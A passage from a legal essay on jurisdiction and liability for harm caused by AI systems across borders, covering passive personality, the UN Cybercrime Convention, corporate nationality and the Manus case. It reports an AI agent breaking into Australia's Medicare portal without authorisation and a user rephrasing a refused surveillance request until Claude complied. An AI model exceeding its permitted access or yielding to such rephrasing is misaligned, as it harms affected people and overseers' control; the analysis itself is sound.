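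In the worked case, the injured patient is a citizen of E. If E is France, she is incapacitated for more than three months and she files a complaint, French prosecutors could treat her injury as an imprisonable offence of carelessness. If E is Germany, German prosecutors would also need to show that the conduct was a crime where it took place. If E is the United States, section 2332 would not apply, because nobody meant to coerce anyone.

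### The fair-notice objection

Moore's complaint about the commercial city can be set out as an argument:

1. A state may fairly punish someone only if she could have known, when she acted, that its law applied to her.
2. Under passive personality, a state's law applies because of the victim's nationality.
3. People often cannot know the nationality of those they harm.
4. So passive personality often leads to unfair punishment.

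The argument is valid, and the second premise is only a definition. The third premise was true of Moore's city and is even more true online. Defenders of passive personality therefore either argue that people need less warning than the first premise requires, or propose limiting it to cases where people have enough warning.

One reply is that nobody needs special warning about grave crimes. A bomber knows that murder is a crime everywhere, and he has no right to expect that his victims will come from a country with lenient penalties. Scher-Zagier would rather abolish passive personality, but would accept it for violent acts that every United Nations member punishes, and would include some computer attacks, such as interference with a pacemaker.

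This reply works for a developer who builds a system to help people make nerve gas and offers it worldwide, but not for the developer of an ordinary model with users in every country. Its output may libel a politician, insult a religion or give bad medical advice, and states disagree about whether each of those is a crime. Even when they agree, they may punish it very differently. Bayard's department complained that what would have been at most a misdemeanour in the United States was a serious felony in Mexico.

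Another reply is to require dual criminality. The engineer in C would then need to know only C's law, which is reasonable to expect. But if a model has users everywhere, this protection depends on what counts as the place of the offence. German law can locate an offence either where a person acted or where the harm occurred. If the patient's location is enough, the engineer must know the law of every country where someone might open the app. A legislature that wants dual criminality to protect developers should therefore specify the law of the place where the developer worked.

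Dual criminality also does not limit how many states may prosecute. If C punishes careless testing, the engineer has notice that it is a crime, but not that forty states might each charge her. Scher-Zagier adds that two repressive governments could outlaw the same criticism and then prosecute each other's citizens for it.

Some scholars would confine passive personality to offenders who choose their victims by nationality. Such an offender knows the victim's nationality, so the objection does not apply. If a gang used a voice-cloning system to find and defraud Korean students around the world, it could hardly object to being tried under Korean law. But the developer of a general-purpose model has not singled anyone out. A company that sells a Korean-language service in Seoul is targeting a market, and Korea already has territorial jurisdiction over what it does there.

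But a company with users in every country cannot really plead ignorance. It knows that some of its users are French, even if it doesn't know which ones. The original objection is therefore weaker for a global AI company than for Moore's city-dweller.

The company can do little with this knowledge. If it dislikes French territorial rules, it can stop offering the service in France. To avoid French passive personality jurisdiction, it would have to turn away French citizens in Tokyo and Toronto, which would mean checking every user's passport. A developer who has published a model's weights cannot turn anyone away. For AI, the lack of a practical way to avoid this jurisdiction is a better objection to it than the lack of notice.

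### Article 22 of the UN Cybercrime Convention

The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Convention against Cybercrime on 24 December 2024. Article 22 requires each member state to establish jurisdiction over the treaty's offences when they are committed on its territory or aboard its ships and aircraft. Under paragraph 2(a), a state may also establish jurisdiction when the offence "is committed against a national of that State Party". The treaty therefore makes passive personality jurisdiction optional, and allows it for crimes other than terrorism and violence.

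Negotiators copied that wording from earlier treaties on organised crime and corruption, apparently with little debate. A draft from January 2023 would have protected companies as well as people, but the negotiators removed that part. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a Council of Europe treaty of 2001, neither provides for passive personality nor forbids it.

The new treaty takes effect ninety days after the fortieth ratification. About seventy states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, but a signature alone does not bind a state. At the end of that year, ratifications were still far short of forty. The organised crime convention took almost three years to reach forty ratifications.

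Scher-Zagier argues that the treaty will help governments to pursue their critics abroad. The treaty leaves each state considerable freedom to define the offences. For example, a state can choose whether illegal access to a computer requires a dishonest motive. Members must also give each other "the widest measure" of legal assistance, although they can choose to refuse if the conduct is not a crime under their own law. Scher-Zagier's main example is a journalist who reports on an exposed database, and the same reasoning would apply to a researcher who gets a chatbot to reveal its users' records to prove that it is unsafe. Any state whose citizens were among those users could claim jurisdiction over her.

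Governments already misuse cybercrime laws in this way. Scher-Zagier describes how Pakistan arrested two journalists in 2021, apparently for political commentary, on allegations that included electronic forgery and transmitting malicious code.

The treaty lets a state refuse to help if it has substantial grounds for believing that the real purpose of a request is to punish someone for her political opinions, or if helping would harm its own essential interests. Turkey does not have to hand over an American journalist to Russia. Russia's criminal code already covered foreigners who harm Russians abroad. The treaty would mainly make such a claim of jurisdiction more respectable and give a willing partner a framework for acting on it. That is a smaller change than Scher-Zagier suggests, but it could still matter to a researcher who changes planes in that partner's capital.

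Scher-Zagier also expects the treaty to move customary law towards passive personality for crimes of all kinds. This is more speculative, because the corruption and organised crime treaties have contained the same wording for two decades without that effect. He answers that those treaties dealt with narrow subjects, while almost any offence can now involve a computer. He recommends that states which object enter a reservation, a formal statement limiting what they accept, when they join.

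Finally, he argues that passive personality is unnecessary for cybercrime because effects jurisdiction and the protective principle cover the cases that matter. An incident in Australia is a good test of this argument.

### The Medicare portal

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses government emails and text messages to reconstruct the June 2026 break-in at the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual public safeguards, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then turned to the Medicare portal, found a way to make the server carry out its instructions, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

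OpenAI told the Australian agency responsible that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, after reviewing old training and evaluation runs. The company did not tell Australia until 10 September, twelve weeks after the intrusion, when it emailed an address meant for public tips. Staff noticed the message the next afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email arrived.

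OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia*, published on 28 September 2026, admitted that the company's models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation, and apologised. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), called both the timing and the method of disclosure inadequate and recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting with deadlines.

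It is less clear what the police will do. In late September, The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) described law enforcement action as possible. At a press conference on 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law. He did not answer directly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

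The government did announce a new AI safety regulator that day, with power to penalise companies that fail to report incidents quickly. It also accepted recommendations to consider reforming the criminal law. One suggestion was a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model engages in harmful conduct that the company did not take reasonable steps to stop.

Australia can rely on territory if the server was there. Even if it wasn't, Australia can rely on effects, because the agent added a file to a government system. Its federal computer offences apply to a foreigner abroad if a result of the conduct occurs in Australia. The obstacle to a prosecution is more likely to be proving that a human at OpenAI had the guilty state of mind those offences require.

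Australia could also invoke the protective principle, because the target was part of its government. The fit is somewhat weaker because Albanese called the direct consequences minor, and reading a statistics server's settings does not obviously threaten a state's basic functions. The claim would be strong if an agent had stopped Medicare payments.

Passive personality fits worst because it requires a victim who is a national, and OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's personal information. Treating the Australian state as the injured "national" would amount to applying the protective principle.

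### Changing the facts

If the agent had copied patients' records from the same server, Australian citizens would be victims and Australia could invoke passive personality. It would gain nothing by doing so, because territorial and effects jurisdiction would already cover the intrusion, including for foreign residents whose records were in the same files.

If the records were instead on a contractor's server in Singapore, Australia would lose its claim based on the server's location. But if criminals used the records to blackmail patients in Sydney, the harm would still occur in Australia. The protective principle might also apply if the theft disrupted the health system.

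These grounds disappear only if the patient is outside Australia as well. Suppose she has lived in Chile for ten years and a private clinic there treats her. An American company has built an AI agent and runs it from the United States. The agent breaks into the clinic's computers and changes her prescription, and she dies. Chile has territorial jurisdiction, the United States can claim both territory and active personality, and Australia has only passive personality.

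After the 2002 Bali bombings, which killed 88 Australians, Australia's parliament made it an offence to kill or seriously harm an Australian citizen or resident abroad. Prosecution under this law, Division 115 of the federal Criminal Code, requires the Attorney-General's consent. The law reaches further than section 2332 because it does not require a terrorist motive. But the accused must have intended serious harm or been reckless about it, so ordinary carelessness in testing the agent would not be enough.

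If the agent had only leaked the woman's records in Chile, Division 115 would not apply, nor would the ordinary computer offences unless some result occurred in Australia. Parliament could close that gap by applying a "failure to prevent" offence wherever an Australian is harmed. That would extend passive personality well beyond violence, to companies that may not have known an Australian was involved. A rule limited to harm in Australia would cover another Medicare incident without that extension.

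The fatal case is different. Australia has little to add if Chile and the United States both investigate properly, but if neither does, an Australian prosecution may be the only one available. If the company's managers knew that the agent might kill a patient somewhere and ran it anyway, it is a poor excuse that they had never heard of this patient and did not know she was Australian.

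## Deciding the nationality of people, companies and AI systems

If the Australian patient in Chile had given up her citizenship a year before she died, Australia would have lost its only claim to jurisdiction, even though the rest of the case would have been the same. A rule based on nationality works only if a court can tell who is a national, and people and companies can sometimes choose their nationality.

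Under a convention signed at The Hague in 1930, each state decides under its own law who its nationals are, and other states normally accept the result. A passport usually settles a person's nationality. A company's nationality is harder to determine, and AI systems have no nationality.

### Second passports and surrendered ones

The Hague convention allows each of a dual national's two states to treat her as its own national. Tomoya Kawakita, a dual national born in California to Japanese parents, spent the Second World War in Japan. He worked as an interpreter at a plant that used American prisoners as labourers, and he abused some of them. He later returned to California, where a former prisoner recognised him. Kawakita argued that he had given up his American citizenship by living as a Japanese national. The US Supreme Court disagreed in 1952 and upheld his conviction for treason.

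An engineer with passports from B and D must obey both states' laws on AI wherever she works. She can usually obey both by following the stricter one, unless D requires something that B forbids. If a victim has two passports, both states can claim jurisdiction under the passive personality principle.

Residence is easier to end than citizenship. A foreigner living in B can escape a law on residents by moving away, but a citizen of B has to renounce her nationality to escape a law on citizens. This might work if she does it before she trains a model, but not if she waits until after the offence. The United States lets its citizens renounce at a consulate abroad even if this leaves them stateless, whereas Britain requires its citizens to have or be about to acquire another nationality. Most people would be reluctant to lose the right to live at home, but a rich developer with a second passport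 might accept it.

### What Nottebohm decided

Friedrich Nottebohm, a German businessman, had lived in Guatemala since 1905. In October 1939, a month after war broke out, he obtained the nationality of neutral Liechtenstein, which waived its usual requirement of three years' residence. He then returned to Guatemala. In 1943, after Guatemala had joined the war against Germany, its authorities arrested him and handed him to the United States for internment. Guatemala later took his property, and Liechtenstein sued on his behalf.

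In 1955 the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, rejected Liechtenstein's claim by eleven votes to three. It said nationality rests on "a genuine connection of existence, interests and sentiments", and found that Nottebohm had hardly any connection with Liechtenstein. Guatemala therefore did not have to accept Liechtenstein as his protector. He had lost his German nationality when he naturalised, so the ruling left him with no state that could bring the claim.

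The Nottebohm decision is narrower than its reputation suggests. The case concerned diplomatic protection, in which one state makes a claim against another over an injury to its national. The judges did not decide whether Nottebohm was a citizen under Liechtenstein's own law, or say that a state needs a genuine link before it can punish its own citizen. Even for diplomatic protection, the UN's International Law Commission declined to adopt a general genuine-link requirement in its 2006 draft articles, partly because millions of people no longer have close ties to their state of nationality and would lose its protection.

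*Nottebohm* is thus a poor defence for the Australian-born woman with an inherited British passport if Britain prosecutes her for something she did in Australia. It fits passive personality better, because there, as in *Nottebohm*, a state asserts an interest in its national's injury against an outsider. If E had sold the injured patient a passport a week before she used the medical system, C could make a respectable argument by analogy with *Nottebohm* for refusing to extradite the engineer.

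### Incorporation, seat and control

States use three main tests for a company's nationality. Under the incorporation test, which American and English law generally apply, a company belongs to the state under whose law it incorporated. Under the seat test, it belongs to the state from which its managers actually run it. Under the control test, its nationality depends on that of the people who own or direct it. States have used the control test mostly in wartime. In 1916, for example, the House of Lords treated an English tyre company as an enemy because Germans ran it and held all but one of its shares.

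The leading international case, Barcelona Traction, supports basing a company's nationality on where it was incorporated. The company supplied electricity in Catalonia through its subsidiaries but was incorporated in Toronto in 1911. A Spanish court declared it bankrupt in 1948, and Belgium sued Spain because Belgians owned most of the shares. The International Court of Justice dismissed the case in 1970, holding that a claim for harm to a company normally belongs to the state where the company was incorporated and has its registered office. Only Canada could have sued, and it had stopped pressing the matter years earlier.

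The Court declined to apply the *Nottebohm* test to companies. But it observed that Barcelona Traction had kept its office, accounts and share register in Canada for decades, so it did not have to rule on a company with only a nominal presence in the state where it was incorporated. The International Law Commission's 2006 draft articles address that situation. They generally give a company the nationality of the state where it was incorporated, but assign it to another state if foreigners control the company, it has no substantial business where it was incorporated, and its seat of management and its financial control are both in that other state.

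Like *Nottebohm*, *Barcelona Traction* concerned diplomatic protection, and it does not stop a legislature from choosing another test for its own statutes. An AI law that refers only to "companies of this state" invites a dispute over which test applies.

### Why a subsidiary is a foreigner

Suppose the company in A creates a subsidiary under C's law to train its next model. The subsidiary is a separate legal person and, on the incorporation test, a national of C. Owning its shares does not give it the parent's nationality, just as the Belgian shareholders did not give Barcelona Traction theirs. A law that binds only A's own companies therefore does not cover the subsidiary's training run. A branch office is different because it is part of the parent company.

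Regulators have two ways to reach foreign companies that their country's nationals own or control. They can define the regulated group to include those companies, as American sanctions on Cuba do, or they can regulate the parent. Under American rules on outbound investment, which took effect in January 2025, a US person must take all reasonable steps to stop a "controlled foreign entity" from making an investment that the rules would prohibit the US person from making. These rules define "US person" to cover citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under American law and anyone in the United States, but other American rules define it differently.

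Regulating the parent is easier to defend under the active personality principle, because the duty falls on an actual national. Treating the subsidiary itself as American depends on the control test, which other states may not accept and which has caused serious disputes.

China's State Council defines "Chinese investors" broadly in its outbound investment rules, in force since 1 July. The term includes foreign-owned companies established in China, according to the law firm Charltons' guide, *China's 2026 Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026). An American company's subsidiary in Shanghai could therefore be a Chinese investor under Chinese rules and a controlled foreign entity under US rules.

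### The Manus case

Manus is an AI agent that carries out tasks such as research with little supervision. Xiao Hong's company, Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, was established in 2022, and its engineers built the early version of Manus. A Singapore company, Butterfly Effect Pte, was set up in about 2023, according to a Chinese disputes lawyer's analysis published by the legal directory Chambers. Manus launched in March 2025, and the business soon raised $75 million in a round led by Benchmark, an American venture capital firm.

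The US Treasury looked into that investment because American rules restrict funding for Chinese AI. In mid-2025 the company moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore and laid off other staff in China. Gordon (2026), in *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*, suggests that the move could have helped with American regulators and access to advanced chips. Such moves are common enough to be nicknamed "Singapore-washing". By December the company had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco.

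On 29 December 2025, Manus announced that it was joining Meta, the American owner of Facebook. Press estimates of the price ranged from $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Meta promised that Manus would have no remaining Chinese ownership and would stop operating in China, according to the Associated Press article *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

China's commerce ministry said in January that it would examine the deal. In March the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, summoned Xiao and his co-founder Ji Yichao from Singapore to Beijing. Officials questioned them about foreign investment rules and told them they could not leave China, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). Chambers notes that the Wall Street Journal described the restriction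 as guidance rather than a formal exit ban. The commerce ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

On 27 April the NDRC prohibited the foreign acquisition of the "Manus project" and ordered the parties to unwind it. It did so in one sentence, without giving reasons. Meta maintained that the deal had "complied fully with applicable law" but did not challenge the order.

Undoing the completed merger took months. At the beginning of June, Meta barred Manus staff from its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). In August, Manus told users that it would delete some of their data as part of the separation. That month, the Financial Times reported that Beijing planned to lift the founders' travel ban and that Xiao had told staff he would soon return to Singapore, according to RTP's *Pequim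 vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026).

Manus was independent again under its original founders by early September, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026). On 8 October its parent company announced that it had raised more than US$500 million (639 million Singapore dollars), according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round, and the Chinese technology company Tencent also took part. In June the parent company had reportedly been considering a joint-venture structure incorporated in China, which could lead to a Hong Kong listing. The business moved abroad in 2025, but it may end up legally more Chinese than it was when Meta bought it.

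### China's legal case and its practical hold

The only legal basis China is known to have applied is its 2020 measures on the security review of foreign investment. These cover direct and indirect investment in China, including deals that give a foreign investor control of a business in key technologies. But Meta had bought a company in Singapore, so Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* treats jurisdiction as an open question.

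Lawyers quoted by the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) answered that the founder could not avoid review by first moving the business between companies he controlled. Chambers reconstructs the argument more fully, noting that the research began in China, the core team came from there, and Xiao still owned 28% of the Beijing company in early 2025. On this reading, Manus remained a single project with Chinese roots, and the sale to Meta merely prompted officials to act. The NDRC's use of the word "project" fits this account but does not prove it.

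China apparently relied on work done on its territory and never announced that the Singapore company was a Chinese national, so this was not active personality in the ordinary sense. The result still resembles giving a technology the nationality of the place where it was first developed. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, calls the principle "substance over form". It is hard to evade, but it gives founders little warning, because nobody has said how much Chinese work is enough or when the connection expires. Founders also have no known procedure for ending the connection, as citizens do for renouncing their nationality.

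The technology-export rules are a weaker explanation for the order. The commerce ministry listed them in January among the laws it would consider, but China has announced no finding that Manus broke them. Zhou thinks the deal probably raised serious concerns under these rules because engineers had developed much of the technology in China. But the relevant entry in China's export catalogue is fairly narrow. It covers technologies such as speech recognition and AI interfaces designed specifically for Chinese and minority languages, and no public evidence shows that Manus's agent falls within it.

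Whatever the legal basis, Chinese officials could not go to California and make Meta return the company, but they could stop Xiao and Ji at the airport. They had this power because the founders were in China, not because of their nationality, and China can also stop foreigners from leaving. If the two men had stayed in Singapore, the NDRC could have issued the same order, but it would have had much less power over the people who had to carry it out.

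China had leverage besides the founders' presence. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *When Chinese Tech Leaves China, Beijing Follows* says Meta likely complied because advertisers in China provide a significant amount of its revenue. It also says Meta risked a fine of $250 million, or 10% of the price, under the new outbound investment regulations. That figure seems to be a mistake. Charltons and the law firm Pillsbury both put the maximum at 1%, which would be $25 million. The regulations were also not yet in force when the NDRC issued its order.

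Those regulations may matter more to the next company that wants to leave China. They define investors as companies and individuals resident in China, which excludes a Chinese citizen living in London. They also treat sending technical staff abroad as a possible export of technology, so a company repeating Manus's move might need permission before its engineers left. This gives China a clearer territorial rule than the one it had to improvise in April.

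### Three hard cases

Suppose a company incorporated in country A runs a laboratory with staff from thirty countries. A can regulate the company as its national. Country B can forbid its own citizens to work there on a dangerous model, but their nationality gives B no power over the company or their colleagues. If only four of the two hundred researchers are B's citizens, the project will probably survive without them, unless one of the four is the only person who knows how to run the training. The ban could also make the work a crime for one researcher but not for a colleague doing the same work.

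An open-weight model can have contributors around the world. One person publishes the weights, another adds training data, and a third removes the safeguards. They may have no company and may know one another only by usernames. The group has no nationality, so each state has to identify its own nationals and show what each of them did. A law against "releasing" a dangerous model might catch only the person who uploaded the final file. B would do better to define the forbidden contribution, such as knowingly removing a safeguard against weapons advice. Even then, B has to find out who is behind the username. The company that hosts the files is easier to identify and has a nationality, but a rule for hosts would cover only the company's hosting and not what the contributors did.

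**A company that reincorporates before release.** A company trains a model in country A, moves its incorporation to country G and publishes the weights the next day. Under the incorporation test, A's law covers the training but not the release. Under the seat test, the company remains a national of A if its managers have stayed there, and under the control test, it remains one if A's nationals still own it. Country A could also make the training an offence, which the company would commit before it left.

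Since 2004, American tax law has treated a company that moves abroad as still American if its former shareholders own at least 80% of the new foreign parent and the group has no substantial business in the new country. An AI statute could borrow this test, so that it still covered companies that had moved only on paper but not those that had really moved. Manus is harder than the cases this rule was written for, because its staff moved too and its owners then sold it to a foreign buyer.

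### AI agents and the flags of ships

People have nationalities and, by extension, so do companies. OpenAI is American, but the agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal has no nationality. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) concludes that the law treats AI systems as objects wherever legislatures or courts have ruled on their status. Objects have no duties for a state to enforce, so active personality jurisdiction, which is based on the offender's nationality, has to attach to the developer or deployer.

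Ships are also objects, but they have a nationality. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a ship has the nationality of the state whose flag it is entitled to fly. It may sail under only one flag, and the flag state must keep a register and supervise the ship's condition and crew. Having a nationality does not make a ship a person. Alexander and colleagues explain that even a lawsuit brought "against" a ship is a way of settling the rights of its owners and others. A treaty could therefore give AI agents a nationality through registration without giving them rights.

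Nobody prominent appears to have proposed giving AI systems a nationality by registering them, but several proposals would register or identify them for other purposes. In 2017 the European Parliament called for an EU register of advanced robots and suggested considering a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most autonomous ones. In 2023 Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed national registries for large AI models. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposed identifiers for individual instances of a system, such as a single chat session, so that an investigator could find out whom to question after an incident.

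The shipping model fits AI agents poorly. A ship is one object in one place, while a deployer can run a thousand copies of an agent in six countries and delete them all the same day. A register of agents would have to specify whether it listed the weights, the service or each running copy. Ships need a flag because the high seas belong to no state, but agents rarely need one for that reason, since their servers are nearly always on some state's territory. A register could still be useful for naming a person who is responsible for the agent.

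The main objection is that developers could register AI agents under flags of convenience, choosing the most permissive register. Shipowners can already register in a state with which they have little connection, often for lower taxes or lighter rules, and Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands have the largest fleets. The Convention requires a "genuine link" between ship and flag state but does not define it. In the *Saiga* case (1999), the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that other states cannot use the requirement to challenge a ship's registration. If developers chose registers in the same way, a treaty that gave the flag state exclusive authority would be worse than having no register, because it would prevent the states where the harm occurred from exercising jurisdiction.

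Port states limit the damage at sea by inspecting foreign ships and detaining unsafe ones. States could similarly require banks, cloud companies and government websites to refuse unregistered AI agents. That would put pressure on commercial deployers, who need access to those services. It would have less effect on someone running a copied model on her own computer, because she has no reason to register it and may be able to pass its traffic off as her own.

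## Connecting a developer or deployer to harm abroad

Investigators could use a register to find out who is responsible for an AI agent, but being listed would not make that person liable for what the agent did. Jurisdiction does not establish liability either. Because the engineer who modified the medical system is B's citizen, B's courts can hear a case against her. The prosecutor must still prove that she committed a crime, or the patient must prove that she committed a tort, a civil wrong for which a court can award compensation.

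Connecting a developer or deployer to harm abroad can be difficult when the harm resulted from someone else's decision or from system behavior that nobody expected. Of the four main kinds of liability, only direct commission and complicity require proof of what the developer or deployer knew or intended.

| Kind of liability | What the developer or deployer did | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Direct commission | Committed the crime, using the AI system as a tool | Usually intent, sometimes recklessness (knowingly taking an unjustified risk) |
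| Complicity | Helped someone else commit a crime | At least knowledge of the crime, and in some countries a wish for it to succeed |
| Negligence | Caused harm by failing to take reasonable care | None, if a reasonable person would have foreseen the danger |
| Strict liability | Caused harm through a defective product or an unusually dangerous activity | None |

Negligence and strict liability mostly lead to compensation, not prison, but active and passive personality developed in criminal law, where prosecutors usually have to prove intent or knowledge.

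### A clinic that means to kill

Suppose the director of the clinic in D wants a patient in F dead. She rewrites the system's instructions so that it recommends a fatal dose, and the patient takes it and dies. This is murder almost everywhere. Her use of the system is no defense, because criminal law has long treated a person as the killer if she kills through an unwitting helper, such as a nurse who does not know that the medicine is poisoned.

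F can prosecute because the patient died there. D can prosecute only if its law on murder covers its nationals abroad. English law has covered them since 1861, when Parliament allowed English courts to try British subjects for murder or manslaughter committed on land abroad, whatever the victim's nationality.

Existing law covers this case well. The main difficulty is evidence, since the director will probably say that the system malfunctioned.

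### A developer who knows what a customer is doing

Now suppose D's security service secretly runs the clinic and uses it to give harmful doses to dissidents who have fled to F. The engineer finds out but keeps sending updates because the clinic pays well. She has not poisoned anyone herself, so a prosecutor would have to charge her with complicity.

The French Penal Code treats anyone who knowingly helps with a crime as an accomplice. In 2021 France's highest criminal court applied this rule to Lafarge, a cement company accused of paying armed groups in Syria to keep its factory there open. The court held that an accomplice to crimes against humanity need not share the killers' aims, so a purely commercial motive is no defence.

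American courts generally also require that the helper want the crime to succeed, although a jury can sometimes infer this from what she knew. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a drug wholesaler that had sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than his patients could have needed. The engineer therefore faces a greater risk of conviction in France, but she could also be convicted in the United States.

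Two French companies have faced charges of this kind over surveillance technology. Amesys sold an internet monitoring system to Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya in 2007. Human rights groups filed a criminal complaint in 2011, and five Libyans later went to Paris to testify that the government had spied on and tortured them. Investigating judges charged Amesys and several of its executives with complicity in torture in 2021. The case had still not reached trial in November 2022, when the Paris Court of Appeal upheld the charges against the company and its executives but cancelled those against two employees.

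The other company, Nexa, was run by former Amesys managers and sold a similar system to Egypt in 2014. In 2021, judges charged Nexa and some of its executives with complicity in torture and enforced disappearance. The appeal court later annulled those charges and made the defendants "assisted witnesses", a status between witness and suspect that lets the judges charge them again if stronger evidence emerges.

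France had an obvious link to two French companies, but connecting the software to particular acts of torture was slow. An AI developer's defence lawyers would probably focus on the same point, especially if a government used the system alongside informers and ordinary police work.

### Cisco and the missing right to sue

American and foreign torture victims have tried civil lawsuits instead. In 2011, members of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, sued Cisco, a Californian maker of network equipment. They alleged that Cisco had designed a surveillance system, the Golden Shield, that helped Chinese officials find and torture them. The U.S. Supreme Court ended the case on 23 June 2026, in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

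The plaintiffs relied mainly on the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which gives federal courts jurisdiction over foreigners' claims for torts that violate international law. In 2004 the Court had allowed judges to create new rights to sue under this statute in limited circumstances, but it now held, by six votes to three, that they cannot create any. The majority reasoned that such lawsuits interfere with foreign policy and that Congress, not the courts, should decide who can sue. The ruling did not affect three kinds of claim familiar in the 18th century, such as those for piracy.

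One plaintiff, an American citizen, had also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991. That law allows claims against a person who "subjects" someone to torture. Eight of the nine justices agreed that this wording does not cover people who merely help the torturer.

Cisco did not dispute before the Court that international law forbids helping torturers. The company was American, and according to the allegations summarised in Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent, its engineers had built and maintained much of the system in California. The United States could hardly have had a stronger claim to jurisdiction, but the victims lost because no statute gave them a right to sue.

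The same ruling would block these claims against an American AI company that knowingly helped a foreign government torture people. David Scheffer, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues who supported the plaintiffs, criticizes the ruling more broadly in *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* (2026), published by the Council on Foreign Relations. The title slightly overstates the ruling's effect, because federal law still makes it a crime for an American to commit torture abroad or conspire to do so, and a developer could face charges under that law. But prosecutors have used it only a handful of times, and victims cannot force them to use it.

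### Gunmakers and general-purpose models

Mexico's case against American gunmakers failed for a different reason. In 2021 Mexico sued seven manufacturers in Massachusetts, arguing that they kept supplying dealers who sold guns to traffickers for the drug cartels. A 2005 federal law protects gunmakers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products. The protection doesn't apply if a company knowingly breaks the law on gun sales, including by helping a dealer break it.

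In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Mexico had not alleged enough to use the exception. The manufacturers may have known that some dealers broke the law, but Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales they had helped with. The manufacturers sold mainly to wholesalers, who supplied honest and dishonest dealers alike. The justices saw this as indifference rather than complicity. The decision ended the claims against the manufacturers before trial. Mexico's separate lawsuit against five Arizona gun dealers, who were much closer to the illegal sales, survived a motion to dismiss in 2024.

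The company in A resembles the gunmakers because it published a general-purpose model that thousands of strangers can modify, and it knows that some of them will misuse it. The engineer is closer to the wholesaler in *Direct Sales* because she knows what a particular customer is doing and keeps supplying them.

It also matters when a developer finds out. If the company learns of the poisonings a year after publishing the model, its earlier help was innocent and it cannot take back the copies. But a company that provides access through its own servers keeps helping the customer every day, so it has to stop once it knows.

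Such companies can learn a lot about their customers. In September 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, reported that state-linked groups had used Claude to build and run surveillance systems, some aimed at dissidents living abroad. In *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*, Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026) call on AI companies to do more to prevent this. A Chinese-language summary of their essay and Anthropic's report, *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* (2026), describes two cases of domestic surveillance that show why prevention is difficult in practice. In one, Claude refused to write a surveillance report, but after the user rephrased the request, it produced guidance that named ten civilians. In the other, the finished system ran entirely on local models, so Anthropic could ban the accounts but not turn off the system.

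Anthropic said it had banned the accounts involved in every case. That would be a good defense against a charge of complicity, and a company that found the same evidence but kept the customer would have a much weaker one. Companies could therefore be tempted not to look for such evidence, although courts in many countries treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Pundyk and colleagues propose that companies flag accounts that combine tasks such as monitoring a community, locating people and guessing their politics, instead of searching for obviously repressive words.

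They also acknowledge that Anthropic's report did not show that the surveillance led to physical attacks. A prosecutor would need to show that connection to charge the company with complicity in torture, as the judges did in the Amesys case. Complicity in illegal surveillance would be easier to prove, provided the surveillance was illegal where it happened.

### A developer who was careless

In the original version of the worked case, the engineer wanted to help patients but tested her system badly. Criminal law seldom punishes this kind of carelessness. In England, however, a person can be guilty of gross negligence manslaughter if she ignored a serious and obvious risk of death. In 1994 the House of Lords upheld the conviction of an anaesthetist who had failed to notice that a patient's breathing tube had come loose.

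The 1861 law also covers manslaughter, so English courts could try a British engineer whose gross negligence killed a patient abroad. But the patient in the worked case survived, so a prosecutor in England would have to find another offence and show that it applied to conduct abroad.

A civil claim for negligence is more promising. The patient has to show that the engineer owed her a duty of care, that a reasonable developer would have tested the system better, and that the poor testing caused her injury. The company in A will say that it released a general model and that the engineer's changes made it dangerous. The engineer may blame the clinic for using the system without a doctor's supervision. Rossini argues in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (2026) that American law still has important gaps, especially for model developers.

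Other lawyers are less worried about existing law. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) disputes the common view that AI is too opaque and unpredictable for ordinary tort law. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light. A court can infer that someone was at fault without knowing exactly what happened inside the software. It could probably draw the same inference from a wildly excessive dose, but it would still have to decide whether the company, the engineer or the clinic was at fault.

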